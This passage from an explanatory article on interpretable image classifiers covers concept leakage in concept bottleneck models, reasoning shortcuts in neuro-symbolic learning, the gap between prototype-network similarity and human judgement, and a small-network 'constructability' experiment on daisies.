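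One remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before f uses it, which removes the difference between 0.6 and 0.9. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes such "hard" models. In the comparison by Vemuri and colleagues, a model of this type classified 63.6% of the birds correctly, nearly 12 percentage points less than the plain one. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) explains another remedy, which is to add unlabeled concepts that can hold the extra information. Because these concepts have no names, part of the rule becomes unreadable.

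In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), leakage varied with the design of the concept stage. A plain concept bottleneck model had a leakage score of 0.052, where 0 means none. A model that represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score had 0.098. An energy-based model, which scores how well images, concepts and classes fit together, had 0.002, but it predicts the class from the image rather than from the concepts. A low leakage score therefore doesn't show that the concepts explain the prediction.

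*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026) tests for leakage more directly by shuffling the concept information so that the names no longer match the images. A model that relies on the concepts' meaning should then do no better than chance, which is 10% for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The paper's own model, which accounts for dependencies between concepts, showed no sign of leakage. A common alternative that needs no concept labels leaked strongly because its last stage uses graded concept scores.

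### Reasoning shortcuts

Leakage depends on a trained f that can exploit small differences between scores. A fixed rule can't adapt to those differences, but if the detectors below it learn only from class labels, the model can still learn a *reasoning shortcut*. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a case in which a model predicts the labels accurately and satisfies the rule but grounds the concepts incorrectly.

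For example, a classifier might use the fixed rule "bicycle if wheel AND frame". Training adjusts two detectors until the rule gives the right answer on four kinds of picture, without any labels for the wheels or frames. Each pair below lists the outputs for "wheel" and "frame".

| Picture | Bicycle? | Intended | Swapped | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bicycle | yes | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
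| Loose wheel | no | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bare frame | no | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Empty road | no | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

All three solutions classify every picture correctly, but in the second the detectors have exchanged meanings, and in the third both detect whole bicycles. In total, 27 solutions fit the labels, because a whole bicycle must produce 1, 1, while each of the other three pictures may produce any of the three remaining pairs (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). Only one is the intended solution, and all 27 have the same training loss.

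The error appears when somebody reuses the detectors in a new rule. Under "spare wheel if wheel AND NOT frame", the swapped detectors accept the bare frame and reject the loose wheel. Marconato and colleagues give a more dangerous example, where a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A detector named "red light" that also responds to pedestrians causes no mistakes under this rule. If a later rule lets the car pass a red light in an emergency when no pedestrian is present, the car may drive towards a pedestrian.

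Shortcuts can also be trivial, meaning that a model satisfies a rule without learning the concept at all. For example, a network that never outputs "zebra" always satisfies "if zebra, then stripes". *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes these shortcuts from those in which a model assigns the wrong meaning to a concept.

Swaps arise because the rule treats two concepts alike, which *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) explains as a symmetry. A designer can look for such symmetries before training, but the tools for this need care. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) adapted a published measure to a benchmark whose concepts have different numbers of values, by padding the shorter lists. By this measure, symmetry left 90.91% of solution pairs unexplained, while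 other measures in the paper gave 0% for the same rule.

More tasks can rule out shortcuts. In the bicycle example, adding labels for "spare wheel" leaves four of the 27 solutions, because the picture of the loose wheel must now produce 1, 0 and the last two pictures must not. Also adding labels for "spare frame", defined as a frame without a wheel, leaves only the intended solution. But a designer needs suitable pictures and rules for each added task.

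Labelling the concepts themselves is a more direct remedy, and a few labels may be enough for simple images. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, give the network one labelled image for each concept. The network maps images to points in an abstract space and assigns a new image to concepts according to how close its point is to those of the labelled images. Training also enforces the rule.

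They added this method to DeepProbLog, a system that combines neural networks with logic rules, and used F1 scores to measure how well it identified the concepts.

| Task | Rule alone | Extra training on the labelled images | Distance to labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of handwritten digits | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Patterns of coloured shapes | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Driving scenes | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

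For the coloured shapes, ordinary training on the labelled images and altered copies of them worked nearly as well. The method also needs examples of every concept. When one concept had no labelled image, the score for shapes fell from 0.94 to 0.65, and when two concepts had none, it fell to 0.42.

The driving scenes are the only real photographs in the table. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 of them with 21 concepts each, and the detectors were still mostly wrong. Their scores rose from 0.08 to 0.16, but this gain was smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 0.15. The detectors improved more clearly at keeping different concepts separate, with the measure of merged concepts falling from 0.82 to 0.35.

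A designer can avoid the shortcuts in the bicycle example by training each detector only on labelled parts and then fixing the rule above it. This requires many more labels, and the detector may still use the wrong evidence. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that a detector can predict a concept accurately while using features other than those of the concept. A wheel detector trained on street photographs might respond partly to the road.

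### Prototype networks

Prototype networks need no names or labels for parts. They explain a decision by showing pictures, on the principle "this looks like that". Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ...*, describe how ProtoPNet, the best-known example and the type that Rudin recommends, classifies birds:

1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a grid of feature lists, one for each patch.
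2. The network compares every patch with ten stored prototypes for each species, each of them a patch from a training photograph.
3. For each prototype, it converts the smallest squared distance d into the similarity log((d + 1)/(d + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
4. It multiplies the similarities by learned weights and adds them up for each species.

With natural logarithms and ε close to zero, a distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.69, and a distance of 9 gives about 0.11. A person can follow this addition but, as Satkiewicz objected, cannot tell why each similarity has the value it does.

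Nauta and colleagues looked for these reasons by changing one visual property of an image at a time (hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture) and measuring how far the similarity fell. The network matched one prototype, taken from a green bird called the spotted catbird, to a patch of a different colour from another species. The match depended on the dotted texture, contrast and shape, and hardly at all on hue, although a person might assume that the prototype stands for green plumage. For a white pelican, hue and the shape of the beak mattered, as a person would expect. The explanations often agreed with what people see in a prototype, so the problem affects some prototypes more than others.

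*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of prototype networks, calls the gap between human and computed similarity unresolved. It describes a bird photograph for which one such network, ProtoTree, gave similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to patches that people may find unlike its prototypes. Researchers now measure this gap in several ways. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) lists scores for the consistency and stability of prototypes, as well as HIVE, a framework for testing explanations on people.

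A prototype, like a concept's name, can therefore suggest a meaning to the reader that the network doesn't use.

### Small networks for named parts

Another way to keep learned detectors understandable is to make each one small and give it a narrow task. Constructability is a proposal to have language models write AI systems as ordinary code that people can review, with small trained networks only where code is not enough. A test of the idea used an ImageNet class that consists mostly of daisies, with a hierarchical definition in which petals and a central disc form a flower head.

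The researchers used a segmentation model to cut photographs into pieces, which they sorted by hand because language models were too unreliable at it. They then trained one small network to recognise petals and another to recognise discs. A further network, trained on top of these two, recognised flower heads with 85% accuracy. The full classifier reached 76% on a test with equal numbers of images inside and outside the class, where guessing gives 50%. An ordinary network with three convolutional layers and 1,000 parameters reached 92%.

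The comparison is less exact than it looks from these numbers. An earlier version of the write-up reported 79% instead of 76%, and a limit of 1,000 neurons per small network instead of 1,000 parameters. One reader pointed out that a network with 1,000 neurons is much larger than one with 1,000 parameters. If the earlier description was right, the ordinary network won with far fewer parameters. The test also covered only one class.

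The experiment also falls short of a written rule over learned parts, because training determined how petals and discs combine into a flower head. Naming the parts only makes it easier to find which stage failed. The definitions also didn't stay short. When the researchers had the language model Claude revise a hierarchy of parts to fit one training image after another, the hierarchy kept growing in proportion to the number of images.
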